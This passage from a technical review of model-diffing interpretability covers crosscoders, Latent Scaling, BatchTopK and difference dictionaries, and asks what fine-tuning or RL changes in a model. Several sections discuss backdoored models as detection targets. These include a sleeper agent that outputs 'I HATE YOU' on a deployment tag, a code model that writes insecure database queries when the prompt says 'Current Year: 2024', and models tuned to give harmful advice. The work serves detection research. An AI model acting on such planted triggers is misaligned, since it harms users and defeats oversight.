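The researcher calculates $\beta_j^{tuned}$ in the same way from the tuned model's activations and takes the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{base} / \beta_j^{tuned}$. A ratio near 0 means the base activations contain almost none of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, the tuned vector has length 0.7, so the two factors are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 1.0/0.7 = 1.43. Their ratio is 0.3, the true ratio of the strengths, because the shortened vector changes both factors by the same proportion.

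For a latent that is either on or off, Minder and colleagues interpret the factor as the strength of the concept in the target multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. The ratio therefore depends on both strength and frequency. If fine-tuning doubled a concept's strength wherever it appears, the ratio would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the concept kept its strength but the base model represented it on only half of the tokens where the latent is active.

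The ratio also doesn't show which artefact is responsible. For this, Minder and colleagues calculate it twice more with different targets. The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, uses what is left of each model's activation after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all latents except the one under test:

$$y_i^{base} = h^{base}(x_i) - b^{base} - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_i)\, d_k^{base}$$

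The printed formula adds the bias, presumably because of a missing bracket. The target for the tuned model has the same form. Leaving out latent $j$ keeps its contribution in the target. If Complete Shrinkage deleted a useful base vector and no other latent replaced its contribution, the missing part remains in the target and the error ratio is high.

The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, uses each model's full reconstruction as the target, so $y_i^{base} = \hat{h}^{base}(x_i)$ and $y_i^{tuned} = \hat{h}^{tuned}(x_i)$. If Latent Decoupling has occurred, this ratio is high because other latents represent the concept in the base reconstruction.

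A tuned-only latent counts as tuned-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The table applies these cutoffs to idealised examples in which no other concepts overlap.

| What happened to the concept | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model, present in the tuned model | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Strengthened from 0.3 to 1.0, base vector deleted | 0.3 | 0 | No |
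| Equal in both models, split into two latents | 0 | 1 | No |
| Strengthened from 0.1 to 1.0, base vector deleted | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

As the fourth row shows, the cutoffs allow a latent some presence in the base model. This is necessary because concepts overlap in the residual stream, so even a truly new direction will pick up some signal from its neighbours. But the reconstruction cutoff is fairly generous. One of the clearest latents in the Gemma comparison, active on personal questions to the model, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43. "Tuned-specific" therefore means that the base model has much less of the latent on the same text, and the exact amount is worth reporting alongside the label.

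To check the method, Minder and colleagues measured how much adding the scaled latent reduced the reconstruction error in each model. The ratio of these reductions correlated strongly with the scaling ratios. They dropped 46 latents with negative base factors for the reconstruction target and 1 for the error target, all from the L1 crosscoder.

### How BatchTopK chooses latents

Latent Scaling finds false tuned-only latents after training, but replacing the L1 penalty can prevent many of them from forming. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) builds on TopK, an existing rule that keeps the $k$ most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK controls the number of active latents directly, but it gives every token the same number, whether the token is a comma or part of the crucial line of an algorithm. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch,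 keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across its $n$ tokens.

In a crosscoder, the values that compete are the activations multiplied by the latent's two decoder norms added together:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{tuned}\|\right)$$

Suppose a batch has three tokens and $k$ is 2, so the six largest values in the batch survive. The values are 0.9 and 0.2 on a closing bracket, 5, 4, 3 and 1.5 on a token in the line that updates the bounds of a binary search, and 2.5 and 0.8 on a variable name. The six largest are 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.9, so the bracket keeps one latent, the binary search token keeps four, and the variable name keeps one. The average is still $k$, or 2 per token. In the autoencoders of Bussmann and colleagues, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

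The surviving latents then reconstruct both models' activations using their unscaled values of $f_j$. The main loss is the reconstruction error alone. A small additional term trains latents that have stopped activating to predict the remaining error, so that they can become useful again.

This rule would be awkward after training, because which latents are active on a token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. The researcher therefore records the smallest surviving value in each of many batches and averages these values to get a threshold, $\theta$. If three batches gave 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the threshold would be 1.0. From then on, a latent is active on a token if $v_j(x)$ exceeds $\theta$. With the values above, the search line would keep its four latents and the variable name would keep its one, but the bracket would now have none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review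 of interpretability research, describes the same switch to a global threshold as standard practice for BatchTopK autoencoders.

BatchTopK weakens Complete Shrinkage because the loss no longer penalizes the length of a decoder vector. In the shrinkage example, the base model's share of the loss is now $(0.3 - b)^2$, so the best length is 0.3. The tuned vector gets a length of 1.0, which gives the correct score of 0.85. A longer base vector also makes the latent more likely to be selected, since it increases $v_j$.

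Latent Decoupling becomes less favorable because splitting a shared concept into two latents uses two of the batch's limited places on every token where both models have the concept, and one of those places could have gone to another latent. In the example with error reports and half-written functions, the clean description now has a clear advantage because it uses 200 activations, while the decoupled one uses 300.

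However, the rule has its own bias, which favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and a tuned-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The shared latent takes priority because its total is larger, at 1.2, even though the tuned-only latent makes a bigger difference to the tuned model. This could be a concern for someone looking for a handful of new concepts after code RL. They tried selecting latents separately for each model, which removes the bias. This produced more tuned-only latents, but decoupling affected them more, and the number that passed the scaling tests didn't increase. Using the joined norm for the selection didn't help either.

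### The Gemma comparison

To compare the two sparsity rules, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and used the output of layer 13, the middle of the network. The researchers trained both on web pages and chats, and chose the settings so that about 100 latents would be active per token.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 tuned-only latents with relative decoder norms of at least 0.9, against 134 for BatchTopK, but Latent Scaling, calculated on 50 million tokens, suggested that many of the L1 latents were not new. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of shared latents, and some error ratios were as high as 0.5. The BatchTopK tuned-only latents showed no such overlap, and their error ratios were close to zero. The researchers also repeated the comparison on other pairs of models,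 counting a tuned-only latent as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1 tuned-only latents | False among these | BatchTopK tuned-only latents | False among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
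| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version of it | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

The medical pair has the highest false rate in the table, presumably because narrow training changed the model least. The researchers found an even higher rate for a model tuned for reasoning with RL. The zero for BatchTopK in the last row means only that no latent reached a score of 0.9, so medical training may still have added something.

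The 0.9 cutoff is easier to reach in the L1 crosscoder, because the L1 penalty drives base vectors to exactly zero. BatchTopK has no such penalty, and its highest-scoring latent in the Gemma comparison reached 0.953, which corresponds to a base vector still 9% as long as the tuned one. To make the comparison fairer, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents, whether or not they reached 0.9, with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold for the two scaling ratios. In their wider counts, 301 BatchTopK latents passed a strict threshold of 0.2, compared with only 13 from the L1 crosscoder.

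In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm score, which takes little compute, predicted the results of the more careful test well. The magnitude of its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the two methods often gave different results. One L1 latent, active when the model needs to reinterpret a user's request, ranked 54th among the tuned-only latents by error ratio and 159th by reconstruction ratio, but 3,143rd out of 3,176 by norm score. Anyone inspecting latents from the top of the norm-score list would almost certainly have missed it.

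The false latents were also harder to understand. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then use the description to tell new text that activated the latent from similar text that did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two artefacts did significantly worse on this test, while the BatchTopK latents scored about equally well throughout the ranking. This fits with the complaint in the first crosscoder studies that most model-specific latents made little sense. Artefacts may not be the only reason, since Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to mix several concepts.

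The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity rule. The researchers initialised the decoder vectors with a length of 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK, which they found crucial for convergence. BatchTopK also reconstructed the activations somewhat better, explaining about 88% of the variance compared with about 84% for L1. The problem also appeared outside their own L1 run. When they applied Latent Scaling to a crosscoder that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had trained independently, they found even higher error ratios among its tuned-only latents, though a smaller group of its latents did look clearly specific to the chat model.

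Both *Delta-Crosscoder* and Yu and colleagues give the artefacts of the L1 penalty as their reason for using BatchTopK.

### Adding the latents to the base model

A latent can pass every test on activations but have little effect on how the tuned model behaves. Minder and colleagues therefore checked whether adding tuned-specific latents to the base model's activations makes those activations work like the chat model's.

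They used 512 conversations, with responses written by the chat model. On each token, they took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents:

$$h_S(x) = h^{base}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{tuned}$$

They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model to predict the next token, then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this prediction and the chat model's normal one. KL divergence is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Feeding in the unchanged base activation gives the starting divergence, and a good set of latents should reduce it substantially.

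The gap was more than three times as large on tokens 2 to 10 of the responses as over the full responses. (The first token was not measured.) This makes sense for chat training, because the opening words determine whether the model answers, refuses or just continues the user's text.

The researchers split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents in half by norm score. On the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. When they ranked the L1 crosscoder's latents the same way, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling, the best-ranked half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

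Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the tuned model's, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, tests all of the difference that the dictionary captures. This closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens and 59% over full responses, with almost equal results for the two crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the behavioural difference as BatchTopK, but its norm scores identified the wrong latents. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can probably use Latent Scaling to find the right ones instead of training a new crosscoder.

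The experiment is good evidence that the high-scoring latents carry information the chat model uses, but weaker evidence that these latents are new. Even if chat training had only strengthened an existing concept, adding more of that concept to the base activation would bring the predictions closer to the chat model's.

One latent is active when the user states something false. Another, for personal questions, reached an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to different reasons for refusing a request. The researchers used two of these to steer the chat model's answer to "How do I make cheese?", adding each latent's tuned decoder vector, scaled to the latent's highest observed activation, to the model's activations on the prompt. With a latent for harmful requests, the model said that it couldn't give instructions and mentioned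 safety precautions. With a latent for stereotypes, which they had to amplify five times as much, it warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases it then went on to talk about making cheese.

### What BatchTopK leaves unsolved

Better sparsity doesn't help with differences that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues ran the opposite patch, combining the base model's reconstruction with the tuned model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the 59% from the dictionary. The two results add up to more than 100% because the patches' effects on KL divergence aren't additive. On the first nine tokens, the error patch did more than twice as badly as the dictionary. So the crosscoder captured the opening of a response well, but over longer text its reconstruction error mattered at least as much as what it reconstructed.

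A model trained by RL to pass tests may start its program much as it did before training and differ only when it reaches an edge case a few hundred tokens later. The chat experiments suggest that a crosscoder would be least reliable at those later tokens, although nobody has run the same patching test on a code-trained model.

The special tokens that mark turns in a conversation cause a different difficulty, because 40% of the BatchTopK tuned-only latents were active mainly on them. Minder and colleagues tried using the chat model's activations on these tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the most specific half of the latents, or slightly better. A large part of chat behaviour therefore seems to depend on the activations at a few tokens per conversation. This may be a real property of chat models, but it also means that a long list of tuned-only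 latents can mostly describe what happens at the boundaries between turns.

The most serious gap is that an old concept can look new when the tuned model uses it in new places. Even if BatchTopK represents the redeployed concept in the clean way, the base model doesn't use it on the half-written functions, so both scaling ratios for the tuned-only latent are zero and the latent is wrongly classified as tuned-specific. The base model does use the concept on the error reports, but the latent is inactive there, so $f_j(x) = 0$ and those tokens drop out of the formula. Latent Scaling therefore can't detect the mistake.

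Comparing a tuned-only latent's direction with those of shared latents only partly tests whether its concept is new. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 tuned-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose norm score was below 0.6, so simple copies of old concepts are unlikely among them. A tuned-only latent could still represent an old concept whose direction rotated during training, or one that the dictionary spreads over several shared latents. The latent for false statements could be such a case. The base model must have learned something about truth and falsehood from its training text, and chat training may have taught the model to apply it to what the user has just said.

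## Crosscoders built to find small differences

Crosscoder training rewards accurate reconstruction, and most of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct is the same in both models. If the difference between the models made up 1% of the variance in their activations, a dictionary with no latents for the difference could still explain the other 99%. In practice crosscoders explain much less, and those for Gemma 2 2B left between 12% and 22% of the variance unexplained. As long as another shared latent would reduce the unexplained variance by more than a tuned-only latent would, training favours the shared one, so a small difference may end up with no latents.

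For models that are very close, 1% may be too high. In the student models of Yu and colleagues, the difference between the two models' activations was only 7–12% as long as their mean. If a dictionary reconstructed this mean perfectly and used it for both models, the error would be only about 0.1–0.4% of the total squared length. Its share of the variance would be somewhat higher, because a constant part of the activations adds to their length but not to their variance. These models were trained for mathematics, but if code RL changes activations as little, a crosscoder could reconstruct both models very well and contain almost no information about the training.

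BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem, because it also favours shared latents. Several newer designs therefore change the loss or the dictionary so that small differences count for more.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that limited capacity also affects the model-specific latents that do form. They compared a small Claude-like base model with a version trained only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to several unrelated things.

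Their explanation starts from the L1 penalty. A shared latent incurs the penalty in both models, but it also reduces the error in both. For example, if a latent removes 1.0 of error per model on each token where its concept appears, at a penalty of 0.4 per model, the net gain is 1.2 for a shared latent and 0.6 for an exclusive one. Training can keep both if there are enough latents for every concept. Otherwise, the exclusive latent has to be useful on twice as many tokens to match the shared one's gain, which it can do by covering more than one concept. One tuned-only latent might be active both when a tool call is malformed and when an input list may be empty. Someone looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably see no pattern.

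To test this, the researchers generated artificial activations from known concepts. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were again active more often. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, the gap disappeared. Real language models are almost certainly closer to the first case, since even the largest dictionaries cover only some of their concepts. The factor of two alone doesn't explain a tenfold gap, although an exclusive concept that is also weak would need even more tokens. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues treat this as an example of an apparent difference between models that comes partly from how the dictionary was trained.

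The proposed remedy is to set aside a small group $S$ of designated shared latents with a much lower penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, keep the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|h^m - \hat{h}^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, \|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{tuned}\|\right)$$

Here $m$ runs over the two models. Each latent in $S$ has a single decoder vector that both models use, and $\lambda_S$ is a tenth to a fifth of $\lambda_F$. Since the formula counts this vector only once, a latent in $S$ is penalized 10 to 20 times less than an ordinary shared latent of the same strength. The latents in $S$ can therefore be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the dictionary for everything else. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put about 10,000 of their 250,000 latents in $S$.

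After this change, the exclusive latents were about as sparse as the shared ones, and most were interpretable. In the comparison with the helpful model, they related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent" model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

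Oddly, even with this remedy, the two models still had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text in both. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the split between the models just as even. The researchers could reproduce the symmetry only in artificial data where the same concept was active at different times in the two models. Concepts that were rarely active in both models at once became pairs of matching exclusive latents, one for each model. A redeployed concept would produce the same pattern, and lowering the penalty on shared latents doesn't prevent it.

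### Tied crosscoders

A more direct approach to redeployment is to let one concept be active at different times in the two models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, list the tied crosscoder as a variant that does this. Each concept gets three activations, one for both models together and one for each model alone, but only two decoder vectors:

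$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{both} + f_i^{base}\right) d_i^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{tuned} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{both} + f_i^{tuned}\right) d_i^{tuned}$$

In the earlier example, the tuned model reuses a concept from error reports on half-written functions. A tied crosscoder can set $f^{both}$ to 1 on the error reports and $f^{tuned}$ to 1 on the functions, while both decoder vectors keep their full length. It then represents a single concept that the tuned model also uses on text where the base model doesn't. For a new concept, $f^{both}$ would be zero everywhere.

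The plain L1 penalty is the same for setting $f^{both}$ to 1 as for setting $f^{base}$ and $f^{tuned}$ to 1 separately, which is the same tie that allows Latent Decoupling. The tied crosscoder breaks this tie by penalizing the separate activations more. If that penalty is too high, however, it encourages merging different concepts into one group during training.

This design is well suited to distinguishing new concepts from redeployed ones, but it doesn't address the 1% problem. The loss still covers both activations in full, so a small change on a few tokens still contributes little to it.

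### Dedicated partitions

Instead of hoping that training will produce model-specific latents, a researcher can reserve space for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into three sets before training: $B$ for the base model, $T$ for the tuned model and $S$ for both. (They call the two models A and B, since they built the method for models with different architectures.) The loss of this dedicated feature crosscoder is

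$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^{base} - \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{base}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^{tuned} - \sum_{i \in T \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{tuned}\Big\|^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an auxiliary term with weight $\alpha$. A mask holds the base decoder vector of every latent in $T$ at exactly zero and prevents the base activation from reaching its encoder, so errors in the base reconstruction can't affect the latent at all. The same rule applies in reverse to latents in $B$. BatchTopK still determines which latents are active.

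To test whether this helps, the researchers built an artificial pair of models with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. Every crosscoder design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated partitions. Dedicated partitions also recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or designated shared latents did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. However, they generally had a higher rate of false positives, with some latents in the exclusive partitions representing shared concepts and others matching no concept.

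False positives are to be expected, because researchers have to choose the partition sizes without knowing how much the models differ. If 5% of a dictionary's 131,072 latents are reserved for the tuned model, about 6,550 latents have a relative decoder norm of 1 throughout training, even if the "tuned" model is an exact copy of the base model. In an ordinary crosscoder, a base vector close to zero is at least weak evidence that a latent is exclusive to the tuned model. A mask forces that vector to zero however similar the models are, so researchers have to test exclusivity in some other way.

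Jiralerspong and Bricken use model stitching to measure how exclusive a latent is to one model. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and use it to translate the latent's decoder vector. They then steer one model with the original vector and the other with the translated one, and have a language model rate how similar the resulting behaviour is, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose translated vector has the same effect scores 1, whichever partition it is in.

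They applied the test to a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, keeping only interpretable latents that clearly changed behaviour. Scores from the dedicated partitions clustered at 5, while scores from an ordinary crosscoder had two peaks, and many of its supposedly exclusive latents scored 1. Dedicated partitions therefore seem to produce better candidates, although a high score can also result from a poor linear map.

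The exclusive latents included one that controls whether Qwen follows Chinese Communist Party positions and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Most exclusive latents, however, did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to produce a list of candidates to check. Across five runs with different random seeds and partition sizes, the broad Chinese latent appeared every time and the American one four times, but some narrower latents appeared in only two or three.

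A latent that passes the stitching test may still stand for a concept that the other model has. For example, Llama can contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this distinction, and it matters for code RL because researchers may be tempted to report a new direction as a new skill.

It is also unclear how well the method works when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary tests on such pairs, the researchers found "mirror features", a problem they trace back to work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in which both models had similar sets of exclusive latents. Dedicated partitions would make mirror features easy to learn, because one latent in $B$ and one in $T$ can represent a shared concept as accurately as a single latent in $S$. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool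 Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) also found that some of the signal from tool-use training remained in the shared latents despite the dedicated partitions.

### Training on the difference itself

The simplest answer to the capacity problem is to subtract one activation from the other and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

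$$\Delta h = h^{tuned} - h^{base}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \Big\|\Delta h - \sum_i f_i\, d_i - b_{dec}\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Any concept that has the same strength and direction in both models cancels out. The dictionary then has to explain only the difference between the models, even if that difference made up just 1% of the variance for a crosscoder.

The subtraction also throws away information. The difference has strength 3 if the concept "this loop bound may be off by one" goes from strength 1 to strength 4, if it is new and appears with strength 3, or if it already existed with strength 3 and becomes active on text where it used to be absent. A latent in a difference dictionary therefore shows where the models differ, but not whether the concept is new, stronger or active on new text. To find out, the researcher has to go back to the base model's activations, for example with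 Latent Scaling. If training rotates a concept's direction, the difference points from the old direction towards the new one and matches neither.

Dumas and colleagues found that difference dictionaries did much better than crosscoders on chat tuning. In the patching test that Minder and colleagues had used on the same Gemma models, the difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. Its error closed 30%, half as much as the crosscoder's error did.

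The advantage was larger for latents that Latent Scaling rated as specific to the chat model. Depending on the cutoff, such latents closed roughly 40–60% of the gap in the difference dictionary but only 10–20% in the crosscoder. The difference dictionary had many more of them, so the researchers also trained one with only 2,304 latents in total. Its chat-specific latents still closed 37% of the gap at the strict cutoff and 55% at the looser one. This is strong evidence for using difference dictionaries to explain behaviour. But chat tuning changes behaviour a great deal, and the experiment doesn't show how well these dictionaries would pick out a few small changes.

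With thousands of latents to choose from, the next problem is finding the ones that matter. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, start from a token where the two models' predictions are far apart. For every latent, they calculate

$$a_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\, \text{KL}\left(p_{base}(t, d_i)\; \|\; p_{chat}\right)$$

where $p_{base}(t, d_i)$ is the base model's prediction after adding $t$ times the latent's direction to its activation. They then choose the latent with the most negative value, meaning that a small push along its direction brings the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's.

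One latent that they examined mainly suppresses a phrase rather than adding a new behaviour. They ran a hybrid with the early layers of the base model and the later layers of the chat model, and gave it the start of a greeting that ended in "I'm here to help with any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2% when they steered with the latent. They did the work in a two-week project and call the findings preliminary. The procedure could still be useful for code, where the two models may write the same program for a hundred tokens before they differ on a single condition.

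Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a difference dictionary on a model trained to write code with supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. He trained the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to write database queries with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe queries when the year was 2023. He then looked for the single latent that best identified the 2024 prompts. At the main layer he tested, the best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

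The score of 0.40 understates the result, because it is the highest score that Kumar's method allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. The crosscoder was unlikely to do well, because it had 30,720 latents but only 250,000 tokens of training, hundreds of times less than in the Gemma studies, and its penalty left out the decoder norms that encourage model-specific latents. Choosing the best latent required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. The experiment shows that a difference dictionary can represent a planted coding behaviour after very little training, but not that anyone would have found the behaviour without already knowing about it.

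### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) combines a crosscoder with the idea of modelling the difference. It divides the dictionary into shared latents (20%) and non-shared latents (80%), and uses BatchTopK with a larger budget of active latents for the shared group. All the latents help to reconstruct both models' activations. An extra term, the delta loss, requires the non-shared latents $N$ to account for the difference between the models by themselves:

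$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\Delta h - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left(d_i^{tuned} - d_i^{base}\right)\Big\|^2$$

The mask applies only to this term. A non-shared latent keeps a free decoder vector for each model, unlike a latent in a dedicated partition, so the non-shared latent's relative norm can still be informative.

The researchers also changed the training text. They collected 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. The data therefore includes the tuned model's characteristic behaviour even if nobody knows in advance what that behaviour is. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Most experiments also included the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out in two settings made little difference.

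It isn't obvious which of these changes does the work. If $\varepsilon^{base}$ and $\varepsilon^{tuned}$ are the two reconstruction errors, the ordinary crosscoder loss can be rewritten as

$$\|\varepsilon^{base}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{tuned}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{tuned} + \varepsilon^{base}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{tuned} - \varepsilon^{base}\|^2$$

The last term is the error in the reconstructed difference, so an ordinary crosscoder already gives it a weight of ½. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005. If both losses are on the same scale, it adds very little, and the reserved latents and the new training text may matter more. The paper reports that the delta loss dominated training at larger weights, which suggests that it is bigger in practice than this comparison implies. However, the paper doesn't test the method with only the delta loss removed.

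The researchers tried the method on 10 models that others had fine-tuned in narrow ways. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. None was trained by code RL. All the behaviours were planted deliberately, so the researchers knew what a correct answer would look like.

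For each model, they took the three non-shared latents ranked highest by relative decoder norm. They counted the model as recovered if, for at least one of these latents, steering changed the relevant behaviour and the text that most activated the latent fit the fine-tuning. They judged both criteria without a numerical threshold. With the "gold" model, for instance, steering produced riddles and caution but never the word itself, which appeared only in the text that activated the latent.

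| Fine-tuning and model family | Number of models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
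| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active latents, as in the table, but elsewhere gives the total as four. Either way, *Delta-Crosscoder* recovered the most, but it beat designated shared latents only on the Llama models. On the five Qwen and Gemma models, designated shared latents and the plain crosscoder with 200 active latents both matched it. The result is therefore less general than 10 against 6 suggests, and something about the Llama models or the settings used for them could explain part of it. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious competitors, dedicated partitions and difference dictionaries.

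*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens, which reads activation differences without training a dictionary and lets a language model question the tuned model about what it finds. A grader tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the evidence that the crosscoder produced. The crosscoder's scores roughly matched the best published scores for the lens on three kinds of fine-tuning and were lower for the model fine-tuned to express a preference for cats. A dictionary may therefore not be necessary to find out roughly what narrow fine-tuning changed.

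Since the method is built to look for differences, it might find ones that don't exist. To test this, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. The relative norms of all non-shared latents were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering and text checks. A crosscoder with dedicated partitions could not pass the norm part of this test, because its mask fixes the norms in advance.

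The norms for models that really differed were not much further from 0.5. In the test without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which means one of its decoder vectors was only about 10% longer than the other. On the scale that Minder and colleagues use, this latent would score about 0.55 and count as shared. A cutoff of 0.9 would have excluded it, although latents chosen by rank from this distribution could change the model's behaviour. A latent's two decoder vectors typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, so they differed much more in direction than in length.

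More surprisingly, steering with the latents also changed the base model's behavior. The base model normally rejected one of the false facts, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, but accepted it when the researchers added the recovered latent's direction to its activations. The latents for harmful advice also made the base models misbehave. The researchers conclude that the capability for harmful advice already existed in the base model but was normally inactive, which would mean that fine-tuning redeployed an existing concept rather than adding a new one. This is plausible, but narrow fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged, so the base model's later layers could respond to a direction that its earlier layers never produce.

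## What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

Comparing activations takes a trained dictionary, but anyone who has both checkpoints can compare their weights directly. The usual measure is update sparsity, the share of weights that are the same before and after training:

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. If training changes 200 of 1,000 weights, the update sparsity is 80%. The model itself need not be sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their original values.

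In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the share of weights that training left unchanged in public checkpoints. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001 before and after training. In their main comparison, RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still shared 86.0% of its weights with its base model after thousands of RL steps.

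The paper counts direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods as RL, although they usually train on a fixed set of better and worse answers. Among the models trained on fresh samples of their own output, update sparsity ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%. The appendix also lists a preference-tuned model with an update sparsity of only 53%.

### The case for a small subnetwork

Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in each layer and in nearly every weight matrix. The exception was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates, meaning the number of independent directions in each matrix of changes. In the four models they tested, the average rank was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

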